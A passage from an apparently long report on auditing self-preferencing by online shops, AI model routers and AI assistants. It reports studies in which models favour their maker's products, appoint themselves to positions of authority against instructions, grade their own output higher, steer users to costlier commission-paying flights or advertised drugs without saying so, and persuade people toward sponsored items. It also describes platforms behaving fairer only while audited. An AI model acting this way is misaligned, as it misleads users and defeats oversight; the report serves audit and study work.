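| Own and third-party pages per day | Variance | Gap detectable in one day | Days to detect a gap of 0.5 points |
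|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 | As in the formula | 1.2 points | 6 |
| 1,000 and 9,000 | As in the formula | 2.0 points | 17 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | Five times larger | 2.7 points | 30 |
| 1,000 and 9,000 | Five times larger | 4.5 points | 83 |

These figures are for the whole shop. If cables account for one page in a hundred, detecting the same gap for cables alone takes a hundred times as long, so the investigator may need to randomize a larger share of pages in the categories under suspicion. The shop would lose few sales from random ordering. Even if it halved purchases on the 10,000 pages, the loss would be about 250 sales a day out of five million.

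### Legal powers to get the data

Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can require a gatekeeper to hand over and explain information, including its data, algorithms and test results. It can also inspect the company's premises and appoint outside experts to help monitor compliance. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. Researchers and rivals don't have these powers, but the Act entitles businesses that sell through a gatekeeper to the data their own sales generate. A group of sellers could pool their data to study how their products do at different ranks, though they would lack the gatekeeper's own figures for comparison.

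The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a separate route to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator can approve a researcher's application and require the company to provide internal data. The research has to concern what the Act calls systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, public health or elections. Self-preferencing isn't on the list, but harm to consumer protection is, so an applicant would have to argue that self-preferencing causes it. Companies can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The Act also gives researchers access to data already public on the platform, which may be enough to compare ranks.

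The UK's 2024 digital markets law is the most useful for experiments because it lets the Competition and Markets Authority require a designated company to change its usual conduct or carry out a specified test. The authority could order a company to randomise part of its ranking. In US lawsuits, the parties can demand documents and data from each other, but usually only after the case has begun.

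### How audits fail

A platform can block an outside audit without meaning to hide anything. Many sites forbid scraping in their terms of service and shut out accounts that behave like software. Some require a telephone number for each account, which makes a large set of test accounts expensive, as Harpenau and colleagues point out. If the platform recognises a test account and shows it a simpler page, that is worse than blocking it, because the investigator unknowingly records a ranking that no customer saw. Running the same searches through volunteers' browsers on the same day should expose this.

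Personalisation causes a different error, because an account with no history sees one version of the page while customers may see many. Farronato and colleagues found no sign that Amazon adjusted its search results to shoppers' demographics, but delivery times depend on the address, and other platforms may personalise more. Researchers can observe the real variety by recruiting volunteers, but only among people willing to be watched while they shop.

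The platform may also behave differently because it knows about the audit. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A platform that knows which 0.01% of pages the auditor will examine could treat its rivals better on those pages, by showing their photos at full size or including sellers it normally leaves out. Where possible, the auditor should choose the pages after the platform has served them. For the randomised slice, which the platform has to know about, the auditor can compare the photos, prices and choice of products with those on ordinary pages.

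A platform may rank products more fairly while it is being audited, and logs from before the audit was announced are the best protection against this. A regulator can order the company to preserve those logs before disclosing what the audit will examine. If the advantage of the platform's own products shrinks in the week the audit begins, the regulator can use the older logs to measure how large it was.

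## Testing an AI model router for bias

An AI model router is easier to check for bias than a shop's ranking, because the auditor can put the same question to every model the router might have chosen and compare the answers. An auditor of a shop can rarely see how well a product would have sold from a position it never held. Cost is harder to account for, because a router that sends a query to its owner's model may be favouring that model or only saving money, and outsiders seldom know what the model costs to run.

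### How a router chooses

A router predicts how difficult a query is, or how well each model would answer it, weighs that against cost and delay, and picks a model. The best-documented example is HyDRA, which Microsoft built for the Auto mode of its coding tool, GitHub Copilot. According to Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), in *HyDRA*, a small language model reads the user's message and scores, from 0 to 1, how much reasoning, code writing, debugging and use of tools it needs. A configuration file holds each candidate model's ability in the same four skills, which Microsoft calculates from public benchmarks. For each model, the router then works out

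shortfall = Σ weight × max(0, need − ability).

Σ sums over the four skills, and the weights set how much each skill counts. Being better than necessary at one skill does not reduce a model's shortfall. The router picks the cheapest model whose shortfall is within a set tolerance.

This rule does not depend on who owns each model, but an operator could still use it to favour its own. Suppose a query needs 0.6 in reasoning and almost nothing else, the weight is 1 and the tolerance is 0.05. The operator's cheap model has a reasoning ability of 0.50, so its shortfall of 0.10 exceeds the tolerance, and the router chooses a rival's model that costs twice as much. If the operator enters 0.56 in the file instead, the shortfall is 0.04, and the router chooses the operator's model.

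The operator could also raise a model's ability score by adding a very weak model to the pool, because HyDRA scales abilities between the weakest and the strongest candidate. If three models have benchmark scores of 50, 60 and 70, the first gets the lowest ability on the scale, but adding a model that scores 30 moves it halfway up. An auditor should therefore ask for the file and a record of every change to it.

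GitHub's *Getting more from each token* explains that Auto also considers each model's availability, speed and error rate. These criteria are sensible, but an operator that hosts the models decides how much computing capacity each one gets. It can therefore partly determine their availability, just as Kakao Mobility could influence acceptance rates in its taxi app.

Microsoft's cloud customers use a different router in a service called Foundry. Microsoft trained it on hundreds of thousands of examples to predict which model will give the best result, and customers choose whether it prioritizes quality, cost or a balance of the two. Bias in such a router could come from its training data, in which case no single line in a file would reveal it.

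GitHub's newest router, Copilot Fusion, can use several models on one task. GitHub (2026) describes one workflow in which an efficient model writes a draft and a judge either accepts it or passes the task to a stronger model. In another, one model reviews a second model's draft. In these workflows, an auditor has to check which firm's model writes the draft and which firm's model judges it.

### Who owns the routers

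| Router | Owner | Models it can choose | What customers can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry model router | Microsoft | 43 models: 24 from OpenAI, 10 from Anthropic, 9 from others, none from Microsoft | The model behind each response |
| GitHub Copilot Auto | Microsoft, through GitHub | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | The model behind each response |
| GitHub Copilot Fusion | Microsoft, through GitHub | At launch, models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Business administrators can see the list of candidates |
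| Cursor Auto | Cursor | Claude, Gemini and Cursor's own Composer | Not the routing algorithm, which Cursor keeps private |

The count for Foundry comes from Microsoft's catalogue page *model-router*, which lists 15 more models than older documentation does. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI still gives it a reason to favour most of them. Customers can use nearly all the models immediately, but Microsoft requires them to deploy each Claude model separately before the router can pick it. There may be a contractual reason for this, but a customer who skips that step never gets an Anthropic model, however fairly the router chooses among the rest.

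GitHub Copilot is a more direct case of a hybrid platform. Microsoft's first coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, entered Copilot in June 2026. In Microsoft's tests, it beat Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on all four coding benchmarks Microsoft used (Tech Times, 2026, *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5*). The next month, Microsoft began moving some features of its apps from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). Two stronger coding models, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, joined Copilot on 17 November (GitHub, 2026). GitHub also added models to Fusion that day (GitHub, 2026), so an auditor should check whether Microsoft's are now among Fusion's candidates.

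Users can't always override the router. In June 2026, GitHub removed manual model choice from its Free and Student plans, according to Dutch IT Channel's *GitHub schrapt handmatige modelkeuze voor gratis Copilot-varianten*. Garg and colleagues had written in May that any user could opt out of automatic routing by picking a model.

The routers that Amazon, Google and OpenAI introduced in 2025 raised less concern about self-preferencing, because each chose within one family of models. Amazon's router on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, picked between larger and smaller models from the same maker. Google's router on its Vertex AI service chose among Gemini models, and the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT with GPT-5 chose among OpenAI's. Such a router may give users a weaker answer to save money, but it can't favor the operator's model over a rival's. That becomes possible once the operator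 adds a rival's model, so the list of candidate models is the first thing to check.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells other firms' models, is a useful comparison because it has little reason to prefer one maker. It may still favor expensive models, since a reseller that takes a percentage of customers' spending earns more when its router picks them.

### A model of routing to an outside rival

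Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *Expert Routing and Self-Preferencing on AI Platforms*, model a platform that answers each query with its own model or an outside one. The outside model is always better, and its lead grows with difficulty. The platform sends a query out when

q + δθ ≥ w + b

- θ is the query's difficulty, spread evenly from 0 to 1;
- q is the outside model's lead on the easiest queries;
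- δ is how much that lead grows between the easiest and the hardest queries;
- w is the access price that the platform pays for each query it sends out;
- b is the platform's private gain from keeping a query, for example because it collects the data or keeps the user's attention.

The outside model's share of queries is 1 − (w + b − q) ÷ δ. Suppose δ is 0.5, q is 0.1 and w is 0.2. A platform with no private gain (b = 0) keeps only queries with a difficulty below 0.2, the easiest fifth. If b is 0.1, it keeps all queries with a difficulty below 0.4.

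Zhang and colleagues also let the outside model improve with use. Its lead in the next period is q + λD, where q is its current lead, D is its current share, and λ is how much it learns from traffic. If q and λ are both 0.1, an 80% share raises the lead to 0.18, while a 60% share raises it only to 0.16.

| | No private gain (b = 0) | Private gain (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside share now | 80% | 60% |
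| Outside share next period | 96% | 72% |

The gap between the two platforms therefore grows from 20 points to 24. It can grow further if the outside firm expects the bias and invests less. Suppose each query costs that firm 0.1 to answer, a lead of q costs it 2.5q² to develop, and it weights profits in both periods equally. Under Zhang and colleagues' formulas, raising b from 0 to 0.1 reduces its lead from 0.31 to 0.24, its price from 0.46 to 0.37, and its profit by 44%.

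An auditor who arrives after a few years of this may find the outside model only slightly better and conclude that little is lost by avoiding it. The learning effect varies, however, and λ would be close to zero for the many business customers who forbid suppliers to train on their queries.

### Price and bias look the same

The formula depends on w and b only through their sum, so a platform that pays 0.2 and has a private gain of 0.1 routes exactly like one that pays 0.3 and has no private gain. Both send 60% of queries out, and we cannot tell them apart however many choices we observe.

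If the auditor knows the price, the bias follows from the difficulty, t, at which the router switches to the outside model:

b = q + δt − w.

With a switch at 0.4, b is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1. If the true price were 0.3, b would be zero. Any error in w causes an equal and opposite error in b.

The auditor therefore needs true costs, and published prices are a poor substitute. The formal model leaves out the cost of running the platform's own AI model, so in practice w means the extra cost of using the outside one. Suppose the outside model's list price is 1.2 cents per query, but the platform has negotiated 0.8, and its own model costs 0.5 to run. The real difference is 0.3 cents, but an auditor who uses the list price will calculate 0.7 and mistake 0.4 cents of bias for legitimate cost savings. The auditor should also check that the platform's figure for its own model includes the cost of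 the chips and, if they are fully booked, what another customer would have paid to use them.

Price changes can show an auditor how strongly the router reacts to price. For example, the outside share might rise by 20 points when the outside price falls by 0.1. But a fixed private gain and a fixed hidden cost would both still fit the data. To tell them apart, the auditor needs contracts and internal accounts, and getting these usually requires a regulator's powers or the operator's cooperation.

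### Whether avoiding a rival's mark-up is bias

The outside firm charges more than its costs, so even a platform with no private gain uses that firm's model less than is efficient. In the example, suppose the outside firm charges 0.2 for a query that costs it 0.15 to answer. Ignoring learning, the efficient outside share is 90%. The mark-up reduces the share to 80%, and a private gain of 0.1 reduces it further to 60%. If learning counts, with λ at 0.1 and equal weight on both periods, the efficient choice is to send out every query.

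Only the fall from 80% to 60% counts as bias, since a buyer who passes over an expensive product because of its price isn't favouring anyone. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view in their proposed neutrality rule, which would let operators justify routing decisions by observable cost, delay, quality or safety, but not by ownership. They would deal with the mark-up separately, through rules on access prices.

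It matters who pays, though. With a flat subscription, the operator bears the cost of each query, and avoiding a mark-up is ordinary thrift, even if users get somewhat weaker answers. With billing by use, the relevant price is the user's. Fusion's customers, for example, pay the standard rate of each model it uses, less a temporary 30% discount on paid plans. Suppose a user pays 1 cent for either of two models, and the operator spends 0.4 cents to run its own model but pays a rival 0.9 cents for the other. A router that minimises the operator's costs will choose the operator's model to save it half a cent, which is bias from the user's point of view because the user saves nothing.

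The operator may also have created the price difference itself, as Cursor does by adding a charge to third-party models. An auditor should estimate the bias twice, once with the prices users pay and once with the operator's costs. If only the estimate using user prices shows bias, the router is probably saving the operator money at its users' expense.

### The audit step by step

1. Draw a sample of real queries, with the users' permission, in the proportions in which users send them.
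2. Send each query to the router in a new session and record which model it picks. HyDRA keeps the same model for most of a conversation, because switching would forfeit a 90% discount on text that the model has already processed. Staying with the own model in mid-conversation is therefore not a sign of bias.
3. Send the same query to every candidate within the same hour, with the same settings.
4. Grade all the answers without telling the graders which model wrote them.
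5. Record what each answer cost the user, what it cost the operator and how long it took.
6. Estimate how quality, cost, delay and ownership affect the router's choice.

The settings in the third step include any instructions that the platform adds to a query. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) studies how a platform could match answers to users' tastes and points out that it can choose both the model and an added instruction, such as a request for a shorter answer. If the platform has tuned its instructions only for its own model, the auditor should also test rival models with instructions that suit them.

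For the last step, the auditor can compare the own model with the best outside candidate for each query:

ln(P_own ÷ P_out) = a(Q_own − Q_out) − c(C_own − C_out) − d(T_own − T_out) + ψ

P is the probability that the router picks the model, Q is the answer's grade in points out of 100, C is its cost and T is the delay. The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when the router is equally likely to pick either model. The key term is ψ, the own-model term, which measures how much the router favors the platform's own model when everything else is equal.

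Suppose a is 0.2, so each point of quality adds 0.2 to the log-odds, and ψ, the own-model term, is 1.0. At the same cost and delay, the router picks its owner's model 73% of the time when the two models are equally good, and an outside model has to be five points better (1.0 / 0.2) to have an even chance. If each extra cent lowers the log-odds by 0.5, the bias is worth two cents per query.

The own-model term lets the router give up as many as five points of quality, but users usually lose less than that on average. Suppose the outside model's answers are always two points better, at the same cost and delay. The router would keep 40% of queries in-house without the term and 65% with it. The additional in-house queries get answers that are two points worse, so the average loss across all queries is about half a point. The auditor should report both the five-point term, which measures the bias,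 and the half-point average loss, which measures the harm.

Zhang and colleagues predict that ownership will matter most for queries of middling difficulty, where the platform is nearly indifferent between models. When b is 0.1 in their formula, bias changes the outcome only for queries with a difficulty between 0.2 and 0.4, which would make up about 200 of a random sample of 1,000. An auditor can run a small pilot to find where the router switches models, then sample more queries from that range and reweight the results.

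The regression also has to suit the router. HyDRA ignores any ability above what the query needs, so a better answer from an expensive model may not change its choice. For a router like this, the auditor should first apply the declared rule, using independently measured abilities and costs, and then check whether the remaining errors favour the owner's models.

Some routing errors don't come from bias, because the router has to choose a model before it sees any answers, while the auditor grades them afterwards. A model that usually answers a certain kind of question well will sometimes fail. Averaging several answers per model reduces this problem and the effect of noisy grades. If half of the variation in the measured quality gap is noise, the estimate of *a* falls to roughly 0.1, and the same own-model term of 1.0 makes the router appear to give up ten points of quality instead of five.

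Repetition makes the audit more expensive. Testing 1,000 queries on eight candidates three times each requires 24,000 answers, which cost $480 at two cents an answer. Long coding tasks cost much more. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) reports an average cost of $5.59 per task for Fusion at its highest setting. At that price, the same audit would cost about $134,000.

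### Grading the answers

The best quality measure for code is often a script that checks whether the program works, since the writer's name and style can't influence the result. Most other answers need a grader's judgement. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI model instead.

The evidence from HyDRA is a reason for caution about AI grading. Microsoft trained HyDRA on about 50,000 queries, each answered by a weaker and a stronger OpenAI model and graded by a third model. To check the grading, three people labeled each of about 3,800 queries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the people agreed with each other at 0.64, but a strong AI grader agreed with their final labels at only 0.24. Garg and colleagues reduced one known error by showing the grader each pair of answers in both orders, but they acknowledge that it may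 still favor long answers, certain styles and its own writing.

A grader that prefers the owner's model can hide bias in a router. Suppose the grader gives that model three extra points for its style. The regression will count those points as quality and attribute 0.6 of the router's pull towards the model to them, leaving an own-model term of 0.4. A router that gives up five points of quality to favour the owner's model will then appear to give up two.

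An AI grader may recognise and favour its own writing even when the models' names are removed. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that when the rival text also comes from an AI model, the effect varies with the pair of models. The safest grader comes from a firm with no model among the candidates. If there isn't one, the auditor can use two graders from competing firms and trust only findings that appear with both. People should also grade a few hundred of the answers so that the auditor can correct any consistent bias in the AI grades.

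Users' choices are another possible measure of quality. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates users' preferences from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Votes capture tastes that a fixed marking scheme misses, and tastes differ between users. But voters may not notice a wrong fact or a security hole in a program.

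### What can go wrong

A model that saw a benchmark's questions in training will score better on them than on new ones. If this has happened to the owner's model, an audit based on that benchmark will overstate the model's quality and miss the bias. It can also skew the routing, since HyDRA's ability scores come from public benchmarks, and the router would then send the model too many queries without anyone intending it. Auditors should use private queries written after the candidates' release and compare the scores with those from the public benchmark.

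Updates can change the router or its candidates during an audit. Microsoft adds models to a version of its Foundry router without changing the version's date, so the current version, dated November 2025, includes a model that OpenAI released in late October 2026. In Copilot, ten models were due to leave between 16 November and 18 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*. An audit that tests the router one week and the candidates the next may therefore compare different systems. The auditor can test both within the same hour and send a fixed set of queries every day to detect changes. If the answers or the chosen models change suddenly, the data from before and after need separate analysis.

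The mix of tasks in an audit matters as much as the number of tasks. Suppose a router gives up one point of quality on simple queries and six on hard ones. If 80% of real queries are simple, the average loss is two points, but an audit using a difficult benchmark with only 20% simple queries would measure an average loss of five. Garg and colleagues found that only about a third of Copilot queries were self-contained, while most depended on the files in the user's project. An auditor who sends short questions from an empty folder is therefore testing only a minority of the kinds of queries the router handles.

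### Tests of commercial routers so far

No audit published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a commercial router favours its owner's models. The closest is a test in *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default* (Masseboeuf, 2026), in which an engineer at the tyre maker Michelin sent about 700 requests to Auto, Copilot's router, over three days in September and read the log of each decision. The first request, a trivial question, went to Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and the log listed no other candidate. A neutral router would also choose that model if it was the cheapest one good enough, but the log doesn't show which models the router had already ruled out, or why.

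Across 644 logged decisions, Auto used six of the 11 models that Michelin allows. Masseboeuf also ran six small coding tasks three times each on Auto and on two fixed models, and checked the results with scripts. Michelin then replaced Auto with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its two cheapest models, as the default for new chats. The test assessed value for money. To detect ownership bias, Masseboeuf would have had to run the same tasks on Microsoft's model and on outside models at similar prices.

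Garg and colleagues compared HyDRA with the Foundry router and OpenRouter's Auto mode on 500 programming problems. Every router chose from the same three models, so differences in the results come from the routers. On settings that put quality first, HyDRA and OpenRouter both solved 90.3% as many problems as a perfect router would have. HyDRA saved 16.2% of the cost of always using the most expensive model, and OpenRouter saved 4.9%. But all three models came from OpenAI, so the comparison can't show whether a router favors its owner's models. Repeating it with similarly priced models from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would show whether Microsoft's routers choose Microsoft's model more often than OpenRouter does. A difference could still reflect skill at choosing models, so the auditor would also need to grade the answers.

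Good overall performance doesn't rule out bias either. Artificial Analysis gave Fusion a coding score of 60, two points below Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5.5, at about half the cost per task. A neutral router choosing from the same models might have scored higher or cost less, and a test of the finished product can't show whether it would have.

Microsoft could test its router for bias by removing its own models from the candidates for half of the users and comparing how often the two groups' tasks succeed, what they pay and how long they wait. It ran a similar experiment before adopting HyDRA, comparing the new router with the old one for 14 days with close to a million users in each group. If users did better without Microsoft's models, the company would have to explain why the router had been choosing them.

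## Testing the recommendations of AI assistants

An AI assistant usually recommends products in a few sentences, so there is often no ranking to analyse. An investigator must also choose which kind of favouritism to test for. An assistant might favour its maker's AI models over rival ones, favour goods sold by its owner or by companies that pay its owner, or give its own work higher marks when someone uses it as a grader. Each kind needs its own test, because an assistant that is fair about AI models could still push expensive flights if its operator instructs it to.

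### Ranking the maker's own models

The simplest test is to ask an assistant to compare its maker's products with those of competitors. *DarkBench* (2025), a collection of prompts for detecting manipulative behaviour in chatbots, includes questions about which AI model is the most advanced. If Claude answers "Claude", that may be self-promotion or it may be true. An appendix to *LLM Whisperer* (2024) compares how models from different companies answered the same questions, with mixed results. Meta's Llama models recommended Meta's VR headsets less than 40% of the time, while models from Google and OpenAI did so more often. Google's Gemma, however, seemed to prefer Google's phones and search engine more than the Llama models did.

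Dubash and Friedler added a measure of quality by comparing AI models' rankings with benchmark scores. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI companies for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational tasks. All three companies' models ranked their own maker higher than its benchmark scores justified, by 0.2 positions on average, and OpenAI's models did so the most.

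That is far less than the 3.8 places that Amazon's brands gained in search results, but a ranking of AI companies is much shorter. Suppose a company ranks second on benchmarks, and its assistant ranks it first in one answer out of five and second in the rest. The average gain is 0.2 positions, and a fifth of the users who take the top recommendation get a worse model. If the company instead ranks third on benchmarks and its assistant moves it up to second in one answer out of five, the average gain is the same, but almost nobody's choice changes. An audit should therefore also report how often the assistant puts its maker first when the benchmarks don't.

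An assistant could rank its maker too high without being biased towards it, because a model's training text ends months before people use it and rivals release new models in the meantime. But if all the assistants are out of date in the same way, their errors cancel out. Suppose benchmarks now rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third, but all three assistants rely on old information that puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI's assistant then ranks its maker one place too high, Anthropic's ranks its maker one place too low, and Google's ranks its maker correctly, so the average gain is zero. Old information or OpenAI's fame could explain why OpenAI's gain is the largest, but not why all three assistants favour their own makers.

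An assistant might rank its maker above the maker's benchmark scores because it knows more about its maker's recent products than about rivals'. This is plausible, because a company can put facts about its products into a model's training or instructions. An investigator could test this by giving every assistant the same up-to-date table of scores and prices and asking again. Benchmarks may also miss a strength of a company's models, but then rival assistants should rank the company above its scores too.

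### Telling a model that it is a different system

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) separated a model's knowledge of products from its preference for itself by changing which model they said it was. They ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models.

The idea came from a failed replication. On ChatGPT's website, the researchers gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each one. It matched GPT with the good words and Gemini with the bad ones 98% of the time. When they repeated the test through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, the figure was 53%, about chance. Unlike the API, the website appears to begin each conversation with a hidden instruction that identifies the model as ChatGPT.

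The figure rose to 94% when the researchers added a line telling the API version that it was ChatGPT. When the line said Gemini instead, the figure fell to 0.2%, meaning the model gave almost all the good words to its rival.

Researchers posed as a software executive and asked GPT-4o to rate a security product on a seven-point scale. The descriptions named different AI models as powering the product.

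| What the researchers told GPT-4o | Rating if powered by GPT | Rating if powered by Gemini | Lead for GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.62 | 0.12 |
| It is Gemini | 5.60 | 5.88 | −0.28 |

GPT-4o's training is the same in both rows, so what it had learned about the two products can't explain the change. The effect of identity is 0.20 points, half the difference between the rows. The average of the two rows, −0.08, is what remains when identity cancels out, and it slightly favours Gemini. The first row alone shows a lead of 0.12, which underestimates the self-preference.

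The researchers ran similar tests on job candidates who had praised one model and on medical chatbots. Across all these tests, the answers favoured the option associated with the assigned identity about 66% of the time. Instructing the models to be neutral barely changed this.

Companies have since replaced the models in these experiments, and the newer ones don't all behave the same way. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test that asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, changing only which AI company a post tagged. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged its maker, Anthropic. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini showed the opposite effect for Google. Investigators therefore have to test the current model rather than rely on results for an earlier one.

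### Coding agents that choose for their users

*The Quiet Bundling*, the newsletter post about the council that Claude kept chairing, also reports three experiments with about 3,600 decisions. The experiments tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In the first test, the agents graded 25 pieces of code that the experimenters had randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. Neither agent clearly favoured code attributed to its own company.

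In the second experiment, the agents wrote software that needed an AI model and had to choose a kit for calling one. Each agent did 25 tasks five times under three sets of instructions. When free to choose, Claude picked Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time and Codex picked OpenAI's almost every time. The experimenters then used invented figures to describe the rival's kit as faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude did not.

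In the third, the agents had to appoint an AI model to a position of authority, such as judging a contract dispute or certifying an election. When they could name any model, both almost always appointed their own. Claude usually did so even when the instructions recommended a competitor.

The experimenters then ran the same Claude model through the API, without the Claude Code software around it.

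| Decision | Claude in Claude Code | The same model through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Picks Anthropic's kit, free choice | Over 80% | 22% |
| Picks Anthropic's kit when the instructions call OpenAI's better | 88% | 16% |
| Appoints itself judge when the instructions recommend a competitor | 92% | 7% |

The free-choice figures alone don't prove bias, because the two kits might be equally good for most tasks, and a developer who uses Claude Code may prefer to deal with one supplier. Claude may also have been sensible to ignore the rival's figures, since they were invented and it called them suspicious in its written reasoning. The comparison between the columns is stronger evidence, because the model and the tasks are the same in both.

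Claude Code gives the model a list of "skills", one of which covers Anthropic's API, and Claude mentioned that skill when explaining a choice. The skill is not an instruction to use Anthropic's products, and it might make the choice reasonable if having the documentation helps the agent write code that works. An experimenter could test whether the skill causes the preference by adding an equally detailed one for OpenAI's kit. If Claude then chose each kit about half the time, the unequal documentation would explain the preference, and Anthropic could correct it by adding a text file.

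### Judges that grade their own work

An AI model that grades answers might rate its own higher because its name is on them, because it recognises its own style, or because they are better.

A model can favor text simply because it is labeled as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred their own summaries of news articles, but reversed this preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing who had written each summary. Writing style may matter too. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model that the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

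To separate bias from quality, an investigator can have two models grade each other's work and have people grade it too. For example, models A and B could each write 500 summaries, and none of the graders would be told which model wrote which summary.

| Grader | Average for A's summaries | Average for B's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Model B | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| People | 7.9 | 7.8 |

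Model A rates its own summaries 0.6 points higher than Model B's, while people rate them only 0.1 points higher, so A's bias is 0.5 points. Model B rates the two sets equally, but people rate B's 0.1 points lower, so B's bias is 0.1 points. Without the human ratings, the investigator would know only that the two biases add up to 0.6 points, and might blame the wrong model.

### Amazon's shopping assistant

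Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus, became Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Amazon says it combines Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova models and a custom model, so researchers can learn little about the assistant by testing Claude alone.

Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reports data from Autopilotbrand.com, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers. The company asked Amazon's assistant 1,963 questions such as "what is the best queen mattress?" and compared the 12,810 recommended products with the results of an ordinary Amazon search. About 64% of the recommendations ranked outside the top ten, and 41% didn't appear on the visible results page at all. Only 14% had a sponsored listing on that page. These data come from a single US account. Mars United, a marketing agency, had earlier found that 36% of the recommendations from Amazon's Rufus assistant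 were missing from the first page. In both cases, an audit of Amazon's search ranking would have missed many of the recommendations.

The figures don't separate Amazon's own products from others. PPC Land reports that Amazon Basics made up only 0.6% of the products Rufus recommended in a sample collected by the software firm Amalytix, and concludes that the data don't support the common belief that Rufus favours Amazon's own label. But this figure, like any raw share, doesn't account for how often Amazon Basics sells a suitable product. If it sold something suitable for only 3% of the questions in the sample, its products would make up 20% of the recommendations on those questions, or one in every answer that names five products. That could be fair or far too many, depending on how good the products are.

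It may matter more that 94% of the recommended products in the same sample used Amazon's warehouses and delivery, a business that Amazon also favoured in Raval's study of default sellers. An investigator should compare the 94% with the share among all products suitable for the same questions, then check whether actual delivery times explain any difference.

To test whether an assistant favors the platform's own products, an investigator could adapt conditioning on observables. The outcome would be whether the assistant recommends a product, rather than where the product ranks in search results. The list of suitable products for each question has to go well beyond the first page of search results, because so many recommendations come from outside that page.

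### Advertising and commissions

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026. The ads appear below the answers for users of its free and cheapest plans, and OpenAI (2026) says that the answers remain independent. For *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, Deda (2026) ran 50,006 shopping and other commercial prompts in July and found an ad under 12,974 of the answers. Only 3.6% of those answers cited the advertiser's website, and 4.4% mentioned its brand.

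These low figures fit OpenAI's claim, but we don't know how often ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands without the advertisements. Deda notes that the same question can produce an advertisement in one session and none in another, so an investigator could repeat each question until it produces an answer without an advertisement, and count how often that answer mentions the same brand. If the figure is again 4.4%, the advertisements probably had no effect on the answers above them. If it is 2.2%, they may have doubled the brand's mentions. With about 13,000 answers in each group, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.7 percentage points.

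This test would miss a company that gets better treatment in every session because it is a large customer. To detect that, the investigator would have to compare mentions of a brand before and after it starts advertising, with other brands as a control for changes in the model.

It also matters whether the model can read the advertisement. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports an experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine in which 12 AI models chose treatments for 33 patient cases. Each case appeared either alone or after a clearly labelled drug advertisement, and the researchers collected 258,559 answers. The models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In a sample of written answers, they mentioned the advertisement only 30% of the time. Most of the shifts were between appropriate treatments,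 so a doctor who checked a single answer would usually find nothing wrong. An advertisement placed below an answer can't affect that answer, but it could affect the next one if its text stays in the conversation. An investigator can test for this by asking the same follow-up question in conversations with and without an advertisement.

A commission gives an operator a reason to instruct its assistant to favor certain sellers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that suggested prioritizing certain airlines because they paid a commission. Users chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial so that a model's existing preference for an airline couldn't skew the results. Eighteen models recommended the expensive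 flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, so an audit that uses only one kind of customer could misjudge the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether any operator has given its assistant such instructions.

People seem to follow the recommendations of AI assistants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI model, after a fifth of the books had been randomly marked as sponsored. Without promotion, about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. With promotion in the search results, 22.4% did, and with a persuasive AI model, 61.2% did. Most participants didn't notice the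 promotion. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, they were as good as the others on average, so the study didn't need to measure quality.

### What to count when there is no list

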